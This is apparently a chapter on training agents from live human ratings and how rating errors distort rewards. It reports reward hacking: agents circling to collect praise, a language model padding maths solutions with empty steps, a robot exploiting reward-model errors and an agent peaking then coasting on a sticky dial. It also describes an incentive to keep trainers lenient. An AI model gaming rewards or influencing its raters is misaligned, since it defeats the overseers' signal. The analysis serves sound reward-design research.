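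Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, a puzzle game slow enough for them to rate individual moves. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines in the third game, while methods without a trainer were clearing five at most by that point. The best of those methods eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines a game, but only after 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the agent to play any better.

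Nineteen people also trained a simulated car to rock back and forth until it had enough speed to climb out of a valley. Their agents did better than a conventional algorithm for the first five episodes and about as well after that. In both tasks, a person's approval sped up early learning but didn't raise performance above what an agent could eventually reach alone.

TAMER's original model was a weighted sum of features chosen by its designers. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network that takes the screen image as input. The method also stored every piece of feedback so that the network could learn from it many times. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, typically giving about 1,000 pieces of feedback. The agents' average score passed the trainers' own after seven minutes. Six of the nine trainers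 ended up with an agent that played better than they did, so they could evidently judge throws that they couldn't make themselves.

The assumed delay between behaviour and feedback affected how well the agents performed. Warnell and colleagues credited feedback evenly to behaviour from about 0.2 to 4 seconds before it arrived. Eight agents trained instead with a distribution suggested by Knox and Stone, with an average delay of 0.56 seconds, did worse. The trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell, usually two to four seconds after the throw. The even spread assigns about half the credit to behaviour two to four seconds before the feedback, while Knox and Stone's assigns less than 1 per cent. Measuring each trainer's reaction time wouldn't have solved this, because trainers judged the throw by the pins and responded promptly once they fell.

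### When the trainer's standards change

TAMER assumes that a given action in a given state always deserves the same approval. Knox and Stone themselves suspected that trainers would expect more as the agent improved, and so would praise the same move less than they had at first, but they didn't test this.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. After every step, people rated the dog on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats), but the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. For the first two episodes, each dog either walked straight through the green squares ("bad"), took a detour around them ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third episode every dog took the detour, and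 the researchers compared people's ratings of its first step.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse tended to praise the step, and the others tended to punish it. The slider went back to the middle before each rating, so its previous position can't explain the difference. People applied different standards depending on what they had seen the dog do before.

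MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *Q* is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* and then follows its policy, meaning its current way of choosing actions, and *V* is the return it can expect if it follows its policy from the start. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. While the agent nearly always picks the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always picks the best, the middle action has an advantage of about −5 and deserves punishment. The best action's advantage shrinks towards zero as it becomes a habit, which would explain why trainers gradually stop praising good behaviour. Fatigue would also explain the decline in praise, but not a change from praising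 an action to punishing it.

The ratings of the dog don't fit the formula exactly. When a dog that always takes the detour takes it again, its advantage is zero, because it did no better or worse than usual. But people gave it a clearly negative average rating of −18.3, and the group that had seen the best route was, if anything, more lenient. People seem to have judged both whether the dog had improved and whether it was doing the task properly. If so, an algorithm that treats ratings purely as advantages is also wrong, though probably less wrong than one that assumes a fixed standard.

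Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback to change the policy directly. It has no model of what the trainer will approve. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, the agent makes two updates at each step:

*e* ← λ*e* + ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

θ ← θ + α*f e*

The term ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the change in θ that would make a recent action more likely. The trace *e* accumulates these changes and lets older ones fade by a factor λ at each step. Positive feedback *f* makes the recent actions more likely and negative feedback makes them less likely, by an amount that depends on the learning rate α. The agent adds actions to the trace a fixed number of steps late to allow for the trainer's delay. A trainer who is happy with the agent can stop giving feedback, because *f* is then zero and the policy doesn't change.

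MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from a camera image. One of them trained it with a game controller that gave feedback of +1, −1 or +4. COACH added each action to the trace about 0.2 seconds late. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, in less than two minutes each. The +4 button had its own trace, with λ = 0.9999. This trace took nearly four minutes to fade by half, so a single press rewarded almost everything the robot had done since training began.

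TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours on the same robot but failed at the two that the trainer taught in parts. MacGlashan and colleagues traced the failure to the way TAMER handles diminishing praise. Suppose that, after many quick presses, TAMER predicts an approval of 10 for staying still and 5 for moving forward. The robot stays still, and the trainer gives one more press, worth 1. Because 1 is less than 10, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying still, and if that prediction falls below 5, the robot starts to move. In the researchers' demonstration, the robot drove off after its trainer had praised it for staying. Under COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

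The robot's only trainer helped write the paper and deliberately used techniques that suit COACH, so the experiment shows what the algorithm can do with an expert trainer. The dog experiment is better evidence about ordinary people, although MacGlashan and colleagues don't say how many took part.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks and tested it in Minecraft. The agent had to walk to a gold block in one task and patrol the edge of a room in the other. Two of the researchers trained it, and it learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. In the first task, most of the early feedback was negative, and the trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved. Their feedback also tapered off with Deep TAMER, which suggests that the decline comes from the trainers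 and not from the algorithm. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed much more feedback before its behaviour changed, and on patrol it sometimes permanently lost what it had learned. It is hard to know how far this comparison would hold for trainers who weren't hoping for a particular result.

### Adding ratings to the task's own reward

TAMER and COACH learn only from the trainer. When the task also has a reward, such as points for reaching a goal, the simplest way to use both is to add the trainer's feedback to the reward. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) showed in a simulated maze that whether this works depends on how late the feedback arrives. Their trainer was a program that approved when the agent moved closer to the goal and disapproved otherwise. Adding its feedback to the reward helped when the feedback was immediate, but when it often came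 one or two steps late, the agent did no better than one with no trainer, because approval for one move kept being credited to the next.

Their own method, DQN-TAMER, keeps the two signals apart. One network learns *Q*, the return to expect from the task, and another learns *H*, the approval to expect from the trainer, with feedback spread over recent steps as in Deep TAMER. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

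*α*_q *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*_h *H*(*s*, *a*)

The weight *α*_h shrinks slightly at every step, so the trainer guides the agent's early exploration, while the task's reward determines its final behavior. In the simulations, this worked better than the other methods, even with delayed and missing feedback, and the agent kept improving when feedback stopped after 30 episodes.

The simulated trainer never raised its standards, so the simulations show that the method copes with late and missing feedback, but not whether it copes with the problem that MacGlashan and colleagues found. Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car to navigate a real maze using a person's facial expressions, with a smile counting as +1 and expressions such as anger or fear as −1. It learned the route even though the software misread about 15 per cent of the expressions. This was only a demonstration, with no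 comparison group.

They restricted feedback to good or bad because they thought people would struggle to give precise scores. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, argued instead that buttons distract trainers and lose information. In GUIDE, the trainer holds a mouse pointer over a window beside the game, and its position gives a rating between −1 and 1 at every step. This is the closest of these methods to a rating dial, and like a dial, it keeps giving the last rating when the trainer stops moving it. A pointer left at 0.8 keeps rewarding the agent for whatever it does, whereas TAMER ignores a trainer who stops pressing keys.

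GUIDE returns to simple addition, so the reward at step *t* is

*r*ₜ = rating + task reward

Zhang and colleagues corrected for the delay in people's ratings by shifting all ratings back by a fixed time. After trying the tasks themselves, they chose two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games. In one maze game the agent had 15 seconds to find a treasure, and in the other it had to catch a fleeing opponent. While the person rated the agent, a second network learned to predict the ratings from the agent's situation and action. After ten minutes the person left, and the predicted ratings replaced the person's for another ten minutes.

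The trainers were 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm, a far larger group than in most earlier work. Human ratings made little difference in bowling. In the maze games, agents trained by the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests had a success rate up to 30 per cent higher than agents that used the same algorithm with only the task's reward, and they reached the same level in about half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, agents with a trainer still did much better than those without one. In the chasing game, trainers with quicker reflexes tended to produce better agents. Zhang and colleagues think these trainers' ratings lined up better with the right steps, which suggests that one delay doesn't fit everyone.

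GUIDE also beat a version of Deep TAMER by up to 50 per cent in the maze games. This doesn't show whether a pointer is better than buttons, because the Deep TAMER agents were trained with buttons and also without the task's own reward. A fairer test would give GUIDE's trainers three buttons and change nothing else.

When ratings are added up, an agent can learn to prolong a task to collect more of them. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents that treated praise as ordinary reward learned to go round in circles collecting it. The maze games happen to prevent this because the agent loses 1 point at every step and gains 10 for reaching the target, while the highest possible rating is 1. Even constant top ratings would only cancel out the step penalty, so the agent always scores higher by finishing. In a task without that penalty, a generous trainer could teach the agent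 never to finish.

### Learning from the order of ratings

GUIDE uses the numerical value of the rating as given. An alternative is to train a reward model only on the order of the ratings, using the preference learning described earlier. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) did something close to this for a robot arm. Their annotators watched recordings, so response lag wasn't a problem. For each 20-second episode, an annotator moved back and forth through the video and drew a curve between 0 and 1 to show how close the robot was to completing the task. Annotators used a green band at the top of the scale only for moments when the robot had succeeded.

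The researchers found that annotators agreed well about which moments in an episode were better but often disagreed about the overall scale. They therefore didn't train the reward model to reproduce the curves. If *s* is the height of the curve and *r* is the model's reward, they trained it on two rules for frames *x* and *y* from the same episode:

if *s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*) > 0.2, then *r*(*x*) should be at least 0.1 higher than *r*(*y*)

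if *s*(*x*) > 0.85, then *r*(*x*) should be at least 0.9; if *s*(*x*) < 0.85, it should be at most 0.7

Suppose one annotator draws 0.2 as the gripper approaches a block, 0.5 when it holds the block and 0.9 when it has stacked it, while another draws 0.1, 0.4 and 0.95. Both curves teach the model the same thing. But an annotator who draws the finished stack at 0.8 marks the attempt as a failure. So the method uses one absolute value, the boundary between failure and success, and it gives the second rule ten times the weight of the first. This is less risky than relying on the whole scale because the band gives all annotators the same visible reference point.

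The reward model then labelled recordings that nobody had sketched. Annotators sketched 894 recordings for lifting a green block and 1,201 for stacking it on a red one, or about 2 and 3 per cent of the 37,900 available. The robot learned entirely from stored recordings, including ones made for other tasks.

| Task | Familiar blocks | Harder arrangements | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 80% | 80% | 50% |
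| Stacking | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Each figure comes from ten starting positions, so one more success would add ten percentage points. When the robot learned only from recordings of the task in question, it failed almost every time, so a large part of the method's value comes from being able to label old recordings with little effort. Cabi and colleagues didn't compare the ranking rule with a model trained to copy the curves in these tests, so we can't tell from the success rates how much the ranking contributed.

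The researchers also found that early reward models gave high rewards to some unwanted behaviour, and that the robot learned to exploit these errors. Annotators then sketched episodes showing this behaviour, and the researchers trained the model again, usually two or three times for each task. In a further test, the arm learned to plug a USB key into a computer more than 80 per cent of the time within eight hours. A person sketched 100 demonstrations at the start and about 65 more episodes during training.

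This kind of curve suits tasks where progress is easy to see. Cabi and colleagues expect it to work badly for walking, where the same posture recurs with every stride, and for tasks where speed matters. A film or a conversation would be harder still, since neither has a clear end state to aim for, such as a finished stack.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, tested order against raw values more directly. They took the recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers and changed only what happened after the person left, when predicted ratings guide the agent. GUIDE had trained its prediction network to reproduce the ratings. Ji and Chen instead compared ratings that a trainer had given within the same five seconds. Each five-second window holds ten ratings and therefore 45 pairs. In each pair, the moment with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the difference is less than 5 per cent of the trainer's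 range, in which case it counts as a tie. The reward model *r* then learns to fit these preferences, on the assumption that the trainer prefers moment *A* to moment *B* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*)))

If a trainer becomes stricter over the session and rates everything 0.4 lower by the end, the difference between the two ratings in a pair hardly changes, because both fall by about the same amount. A pointer that nobody moves produces ties, so the model learns that the agent was doing equally well throughout. That is wrong if the trainer has stopped watching, but it does less harm than constant unearned praise.

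Ji and Chen made the change because trainers often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They believe trainers reward an agent for trying at first and later expect it to succeed. Their plots show the inconsistency clearly in the maze games, but the plots don't show that later ratings were systematically lower, as they would be if trainers' standards had risen. Inattention or careless pointing would also make the ratings inconsistent.

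With the 15 trainers who had scored highest on the cognitive tests, agents trained on preferences did better than agents trained on raw values in all three games. Both methods used the same people's ratings and started from the same partly trained agents, so this is the clearest evidence here that the level of a live rating misleads a learner. Agents trained on preferences did worse when Ji and Chen compared ratings across the whole session instead of within five-second windows, and when they counted tiny differences as preferences.

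Across all 50 trainers, the agents trained on preferences did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure game. This limits the case for using the order of ratings rather than their values. A careless trainer's small movements may be mostly noise, while the general level of the ratings still distinguishes a good minute from a bad one. Comparing ratings only within a five-second window discards that information.

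Ji and Chen then combined the trainers by having all 50 reward models vote on each pair of moments and training a new model on the share of votes each moment received. Agents trained this way did best in all three games, regardless of which trainer had started them off. In the two maze games, they also beat agents trained with a dense reward that experts had designed from distance and exploration. The comparison with GUIDE is uneven because a GUIDE agent learned from one person's ten minutes of ratings, while these agents drew on more than eight hours of ratings from 50 people. A single model trained on everyone's preferences together is a better comparison because it used the same data. It did worse in the two maze games, so training a separate model for each trainer did help there.

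### Rewarding an agent for matching a player's arousal

The trainers described so far told the agent what they wanted. Researchers have also trained game-playing agents on traces in which people rated their own arousal, which record how people felt rather than what they wanted the agent to do. A driver in a racing game may be most aroused just before a crash, so an agent that learned to seek out such moments would reproduce the driver's excitement but lose the race.

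*Go-Blend behavior and affect* (2021) treats arousal traces as demonstrations for an agent to imitate. The agent has no arousal of its own, so the researchers gave it the value from the human player whose game most closely resembled the agent's at that moment. A reward for matching people's arousal is then highest when the agent gets into situations at the times when people reported the level of excitement associated with those situations, whether or not they enjoyed themselves. When the researchers rewarded the game score instead, the agent learned to beat the average human player. They worried that comparing normalised arousal values across people would bring back differences in how people use the scale, and suggested a reward based on the order of the values as future work.

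In *Play with Emotion*, Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to a racing game. Changing the reward produced agents with different patterns of driving and arousal. They also used arousal to choose which earlier situations the agent would return to and explore from, and found that this led to higher scores. They interpret the result as support for the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's view that emotion helps people make good decisions.

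A simpler explanation is that exploring from high-arousal situations gave the agent a head start. In the earlier study, most players' arousal rose steadily as the game went on. If that was also true of the racing game, these situations would tend to be ones in which the player had already got a long way. Choosing situations by elapsed time or distance covered, without arousal data, would test this.

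## What each rating error does to a reward signal

An error in a rating matters to a learning agent only if it changes which behaviour earns the higher return. Some large errors never do this, while others that hardly show in a trace do it easily. For rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the return is

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. An error that leaves all policies in the same order of return does no lasting damage, though it may slow learning. Random errors unrelated to the agent's behaviour are of this kind, because they average out over enough episodes.

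### Scale and zero point

A rater who uses only half of the dial's range halves every reward and therefore every return, so the ranking of behaviours stays the same. Any other positive multiplier also preserves the ranking, provided the same people rate all the behaviours. If one behaviour is rated mostly by people who make large dial movements, its returns aren't comparable with those of the other behaviours.

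The zero point matters more, because episodes can differ in length. A trace of 0.6 for 20 seconds sums to 12, and a trace of 0.8 for 10 seconds sums to 8. If the researcher subtracts 0.5 from every rating, the sums become 2 and 3, and the shorter episode now has the higher sum. Subtracting *c* from every rating lowers the sum by *c* times the length, so the order switches here once *c* exceeds 0.4. The order stays the same when all episodes have the same length, because every sum falls by the same amount, and when the task never ends, because every return falls by *c*/(1 − γ).

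A dial that runs from 0 to 100 gives an agent a reason to prolong every episode, because any second rated above 0 adds to the total, even a miserable one. Moving zero to the midpoint helps only if 50 means that the rater is indifferent between another second like this one and stopping. Raters may instead use 50 for "average", in which case an average second of a good film would earn no reward even though it is worth having. It is better to ask raters at what setting they would rather stop.

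In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw the effect of a bad zero point when they trained a small language model to solve maths problems. They rewarded correct answers and added a score for each reasoning step from a second model that judged whether the step was right. The scores were never negative, so extra steps could only add to the return. The model learned to pad its solutions with empty steps, some only a single word or an emoji. It solved 25 per cent of the test problems before training but 11 per cent after one pass through the training data. A model rewarded only for correct answers solved 31 per cent.

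One of their repairs moves the zero point. It subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

Most steps then receive zero reward and bad steps receive a negative reward, so adding extra steps can't raise the total. Accuracy recovered to 30 per cent, so the fix removed the harm but did no better than the simpler reward.

Setting a rating dial's zero too high would have the opposite effect, teaching an agent to end episodes quickly, perhaps by failing. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models trained with a baseline that subtracted the average step reward of other answers. Answers with more steps had more subtracted, and the model eventually wrote its whole answer as one step.

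Uneven use of the scale can also change which episode ranks higher. Suppose the two seconds of one episode deserve 0.5 each, and the two seconds of another deserve 0.9 and 0. The first episode is better, with a total of 1.0 against 0.9. If a rater's dial shows the square of each value, the totals become 0.5 and 0.81, and the second looks better. The rater has still ranked every moment correctly, which is all that Booth and Narayanan assume a rater can do. That is enough for comparing moments, but adding up the ratings can still rank episodes wrongly.

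### Delay

A constant delay is surprisingly harmless in theory. Suppose the dial shows each reward exactly *d* steps late and reads zero until the first one arrives. The recorded return is

γᵈ*r*₀ + γᵈ⁺¹*r*₁ + γᵈ⁺²*r*₂ + … = γᵈ(*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …) = γᵈ*G*

A fixed rating delay of *d* steps multiplies every policy's return by γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor. Since γᵈ is positive and the same for every policy, the delay doesn't change how the policies rank. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 10 steps, every return shrinks to about 90 per cent of its true value. If the dial starts at a value other than zero, the first *d* readings add the same amount to every return.

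The derivation assumes that recording never stops. If it stops when the episode ends, the ratings for the last *d* steps are lost. If the rater is two seconds late, a robot that places a block on a stack in the final second then receives the same reward as one that drops it. If the next episode starts at once, praise for the stack is credited to the opening moves of the next attempt. Recording for a few more seconds after the episode ends, with nothing new on the screen, fixes this.

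Late ratings also mislead a learner that credits each rating to the current step. Suppose an agent alternates between a helpful action worth 1 and a useless one worth 0, and the ratings arrive one step late. The useless action then gets every 1 and the helpful action every 0, so an agent that maximizes only immediate approval learns to prefer the useless one.

Late ratings do less harm to learners that add up later rewards. If ratings arrive *d* steps late, the return recorded from any step consists of ratings for the previous *d* steps, plus γᵈ times the true return from that step on. The ratings for previous steps add noise, but they don't favour any action over another because they concern things the agent has already done.

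Many algorithms, however, don't wait for the whole return. They add the next reward to an estimate of how good the next state is. If that state doesn't include the agent's recent actions, the estimate can't include praise for them that hasn't arrived yet. The designer could add the last *d* actions to the state, but with four actions and a delay of ten steps there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, more than a million. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) gives the same exponential growth as a reason not to store whole histories. Shifting the trace back by *d* steps avoids this problem if the researcher knows the delay.

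When the delay varies, researchers can spread each rating over several earlier steps, as TAMER does. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a step's label is the sum of its shares of all the ratings. Each rating's shares add up to the full rating, so spreading preserves the episode's total, except for losses at the episode's edges, but blurs the credit for individual actions. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that the best way to spread ratings is unclear and that many researchers spread them evenly over a range based on average reaction time. Even spreading over such a range can fail badly when people wait for an outcome before judging, as the bowling trainers did in the study by Warnell and colleagues.

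A rating delay that depends on what happened can change how outcomes rank by return, even when the return is a plain sum of the ratings. Suppose viewers mark a picture down as soon as a fault appears but take two seconds to mark it up after the repair. Ten one-second faults then count as 30 seconds of bad picture, and a single 12-second fault counts as 14. An agent choosing between them would pick the single fault, although it spoils the picture for two seconds longer. This would be the right choice if viewers stayed annoyed for two seconds after each repair.

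### When the rating depends on earlier dial positions

Most reinforcement learning assumes that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. A sticky dial breaks this assumption, because the same action in the same state can earn 56 or 60 depending on where the dial was before. This difference would only be noise if the agent's actions didn't affect the dial's position, but they do, and the agent can use this to increase its reward.

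In this example, the dead band described earlier has a threshold of 5, and the dial starts at 50. One agent keeps a viewer's feeling at 58 for 20 seconds. Another raises it to 60 for one second, then lets it fall to 56 for the other 19.

| Behaviour | Sum of feelings | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 58 | 1,160 | 1,160 |
| One second at 60, then 56 | 1,124 | 1,200 |

In the second case the dial stays at 60 throughout. An agent that maximises the ratings therefore learns to produce a short peak and then do little more.

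A common way to deal with a reward that depends on the past is to give the learner a memory. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, assume that the rater carries a hidden state *h*, which could be a mood or a bias, and that each step updates it:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = δ(*h*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The reward is then *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁). A neural network learned the update rule δ and the reward *R* using only the total score of each episode. The agent received the network's estimate of *h* along with the ordinary state.

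In one of the five simulated tasks Early and colleagues used, a treasure is worth something only after the agent has fetched a key, but the ordinary state gives only the agent's position. A reward model without memory predicted episode totals with a mean squared error of 7.8, against 0.4 to 0.5 for three models with memory. Agents that received the true reward but couldn't see the hidden state also did badly. However, a program generated the scores, and the researchers knew in advance that two numbers were enough to hold the hidden state, whereas nobody knows how many would be enough for a person using a dial.

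Adding memory also increases the amount of data a learner needs. In a maze with 100 squares, 4 actions and 20 distinguishable dial positions, a learner that needs 50 visits to each combination would take 400,000 steps, or about 111 hours at one step a second. It would take under 6 hours if the dial position didn't matter. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer steps because it learns how the world changes separately from how the memory changes. Learning the maze then takes 100 × 4 × 50 = 20,000 steps, and learning the memory takes one visit to each of the 100 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of square and dial position, for a total of 22,000 steps.

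One observation of each combination is enough only if the memory follows a fixed rule. If people move the dial unpredictably and each combination needs 50 observations, the total rises to 120,000 steps, or about 33 hours. Trapasso and colleagues also assume that the agent can observe the memory. It can observe the dial's position, because the computer logs it, but it can't observe a mood.

With enough data, an agent that is given the dial position can predict its rewards correctly, but this makes it better at peaking and coasting. To remove the incentive to peak and coast, the researcher has to estimate the feeling behind the rating from the dial's history and use that estimate as the reward.

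The same concern applies to trainers whose standards depend on what they have seen, because an agent could earn more praise later by performing badly at first. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal definition that fits this case. An agent has an incentive to influence the reward towards a particular version if the best policy makes that version the most likely one at the end and leaving the person alone would not. By this definition, an agent that sees how strict its trainer is and plans far enough ahead has an incentive to keep the trainer lenient.

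### What the dial reports

So far the dial has been reporting how good each moment is, with errors. Raters may instead answer a different question. After a wonderful opening, a viewer might keep the dial high through ten dull minutes because the film has been good so far. If her dial shows the running total of everything since the start, then adding up the readings over *T* seconds gives

*T* × *r*₁ + (*T* − 1) × *r*₂ + … + 1 × *r*_T

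so the first second counts *T* times and the last second once. In a ten-second episode, an event worth 3 in the second second contributes 27, and an event worth 10 in the ninth contributes 20. The agent would learn to put its best material first and neglect the rest.

Differencing, which means rewarding the change in the dial instead of its level, recovers the original values. The right difference depends on the question the rater is answering. If *d*ₜ is the dial reading at second *t*:

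| What the dial reports | Reward for second *t* |
|---|---|
| How good this second is | *d*ₜ |
| The total so far | *d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₋₁ |
| The average so far | *t* × *d*ₜ − (*t* − 1) × *d*ₜ₋₁ |
| How much good is to come, from this second on | *d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁ |

The formula for averages is nearly useless in practice because small errors grow with time. Ten minutes into a session, with one reading a second, a one-point wobble of the hand becomes a 600-point error.

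Gao and colleagues' other repair follows the table's last row. Each reasoning step earns its own score minus the next step's score, so the return from any step equals that step's score, however many steps follow. Accuracy was 30.7 per cent with this repair alone and 31.4 per cent with the threshold added, both slightly above the 30.6 per cent from rewarding only correct answers.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) consider three possible meanings of a trainer's feedback on an action: the immediate reward, whether the action matches the one the trainer had in mind, or the action's advantage. They prove that a modified version of COACH converges under all three. Advantages are convenient to add up because the advantages of later actions average zero under the agent's current policy.

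People's ratings don't have such a clear zero point, as shown when people rated the virtual dog's usual detour negatively. An agent that adds up ratings like these loses reward with every step it takes.

Feedback about whether an action was correct can also mislead an agent that adds it up. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each move towards a goal and 0 for each move away, and the agent starts five moves from the goal. Walking straight there earns 5 and ends the episode, but stepping forward and back for 20 moves earns 10. This problem doesn't arise in Shah and colleagues' proof for this kind of feedback, because the proof assumes the episode never ends. If the trainer instead gives −1 for each move away, stepping forward and back earns a total of 0.

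Researchers can test whether raters are judging the present moment or the whole experience by putting a long neutral stretch after a very good or very bad event. Raters who judge the moment return the dial to the middle, while those who judge the whole experience keep it high or low, or let it drift back slowly. A sticky dial could also stay high or low, so it helps to ask the raters as well.

### Differencing and potential-based shaping

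*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys the rapidly growing use in robotics of rewards based on how far along a task is. Many methods estimate progress from the time elapsed in a demonstration, so the estimate rises throughout. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) argues that this estimate doesn't always match real progress in precise work, but adds that having people label the direction of progress takes a lot of time and labour.

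Let Φ(*s*) be the progress in state *s*, from 0 to 1. Rewarding each increase, Φ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₜ), looks safe, because an agent that goes backwards loses what it has gained. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show that with discounting the return is actually

−Φ(*s*₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(*s*₁) + γΦ(*s*₂) + γ²Φ(*s*₃) + …)

so the agent earns more the longer it stays in states with high progress. If a robot at 0.9 stops there for good, the second term is worth 0.9 from that point on. If it tries to finish, success is worth 1, and a failure that ruins the work for good is worth 0. Trying is better only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. That caution would make sense if nearly finished work had real value, but a plug that is nine-tenths of the way into its socket has none.

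Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Their method, potential-based shaping, keeps the task's own reward and adds

*F* = γΦ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₜ)

Over an episode, the added terms come to

(γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

because everything in between cancels. The first term disappears if the episode goes on for ever or if the designer sets Φ to zero at the end. The remaining term, −Φ(*s*₀), depends only on where the agent started, so the extra reward can speed up learning but can't change which policy is best.

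Tan and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on three real robot tasks. The robot succeeded 85 per cent of the time with shaping and 41 per cent without it, because without shaping it tended to reach a good-enough position and stay there. Their guarantee is incomplete, though, because the task's own reward also depended on the progress estimate. The robot received that reward when estimated progress reached 0.95, so it could still be rewarded for an error in the estimate near the end.

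Potential-based shaping is probably the safest way to use a rating dial. The shaping terms cancel for any series of readings, so a late, sticky or drifting dial can't change which policy is best, as long as each reading is used once as the new value and once as the old one. But the method needs a separate reward for the task itself, such as a reward for stacking a block. For an agent that tells jokes or keeps someone company, the ratings are often the only evidence of success, and then shaping doesn't help because it keeps the ratings from affecting which policy is best.

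Differencing ratings also increases the noise in each reward. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ, the error in the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ. With σ = 5 and a feeling that rises by one point a second, each reward has a signal of 1 and noise of about 7. Errors in neighbouring readings are usually similar, so much of the noise cancels. If they correlate at 0.95, the noise falls to about 1.6.

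A dead band turns gradual changes in feeling into occasional jumps in the rating. If a feeling rises by one point a second and the threshold is 5 points, the dial stays still for five seconds and jumps by six points in the next. Whatever the agent did in the sixth second gets all the credit. The total for the episode is still nearly right because the errors cancel, so a learner that uses the whole return is less affected than one that learns from single steps.

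### When the people who rate aren't the people who benefit

Reactivity affects a reward signal only when rating changes people's experience of some behaviours more than others. If using a dial reduced everyone's enjoyment by a fifth, all the rewards would shrink by a fifth and keep their order. If it reduced enjoyment of every behaviour by ten points, only the zero point would move.

The distraction of using a dial is more serious when it lowers some ratings more than others. Suppose that without a dial, people's enjoyment would be 70 for a slow story and 60 for a slapstick routine. Turning a dial hardly affects their enjoyment of the slapstick but makes the story difficult to follow, so they rate the slapstick 55 and the story 50. An agent trained on these ratings would choose slapstick for an audience that would prefer the story. More raters wouldn't help, because the dial would distract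 them all in the same way.

The risk depends on what the agent is for. When a trainer rates a robot's progress at stacking blocks, the act of rating doesn't affect where the blocks end up. But if the agent is meant to amuse, comfort or teach the person using the dial, the act of rating can change how amused or comforted that person feels, or how much they learn.

### Checks to run before training

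Raters can start with a signal whose true value the researcher knows, such as the green screen described earlier. Having them rate several known signals of different lengths, then checking whether the summed ratings rank the signals correctly, is more informative than checking correlation alone. A trace that is 0.3 too high throughout can correlate highly with the true values and still rank a long, poor episode above a short, good one.

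Researchers can use the same recordings to estimate each rater's lag, threshold and overshoot. They can then apply these errors to a simulated reward and train an agent on the result, which takes no more human time. An agent that learns the wrong behaviour from a reward with only these errors is unlikely to do better with a real audience.

Repeating a segment can reveal rating errors even when the material has no known true value. The researcher inserts the same short passage early and late in a session, sometimes after a good stretch and sometimes after a bad one, in random order. If the passage's ratings have a standard deviation of 8 points and two behaviours differ by 3, the sample-size formula given earlier yields about 114 ratings of each behaviour. If the passage scores 6 points higher whenever it follows a good stretch, extra ratings won't remove this bias, and the reward model has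 to include the earlier dial ratings as input. When having seen the passage before would change its rating, it is better to use different viewers for the two positions.

To check whether the rewards apply to ordinary users, researchers can show the same episodes to people without a dial and then ask which they would like more of. If their choices rank the behaviours differently than the raters' summed traces do, reactivity is one possible reason.

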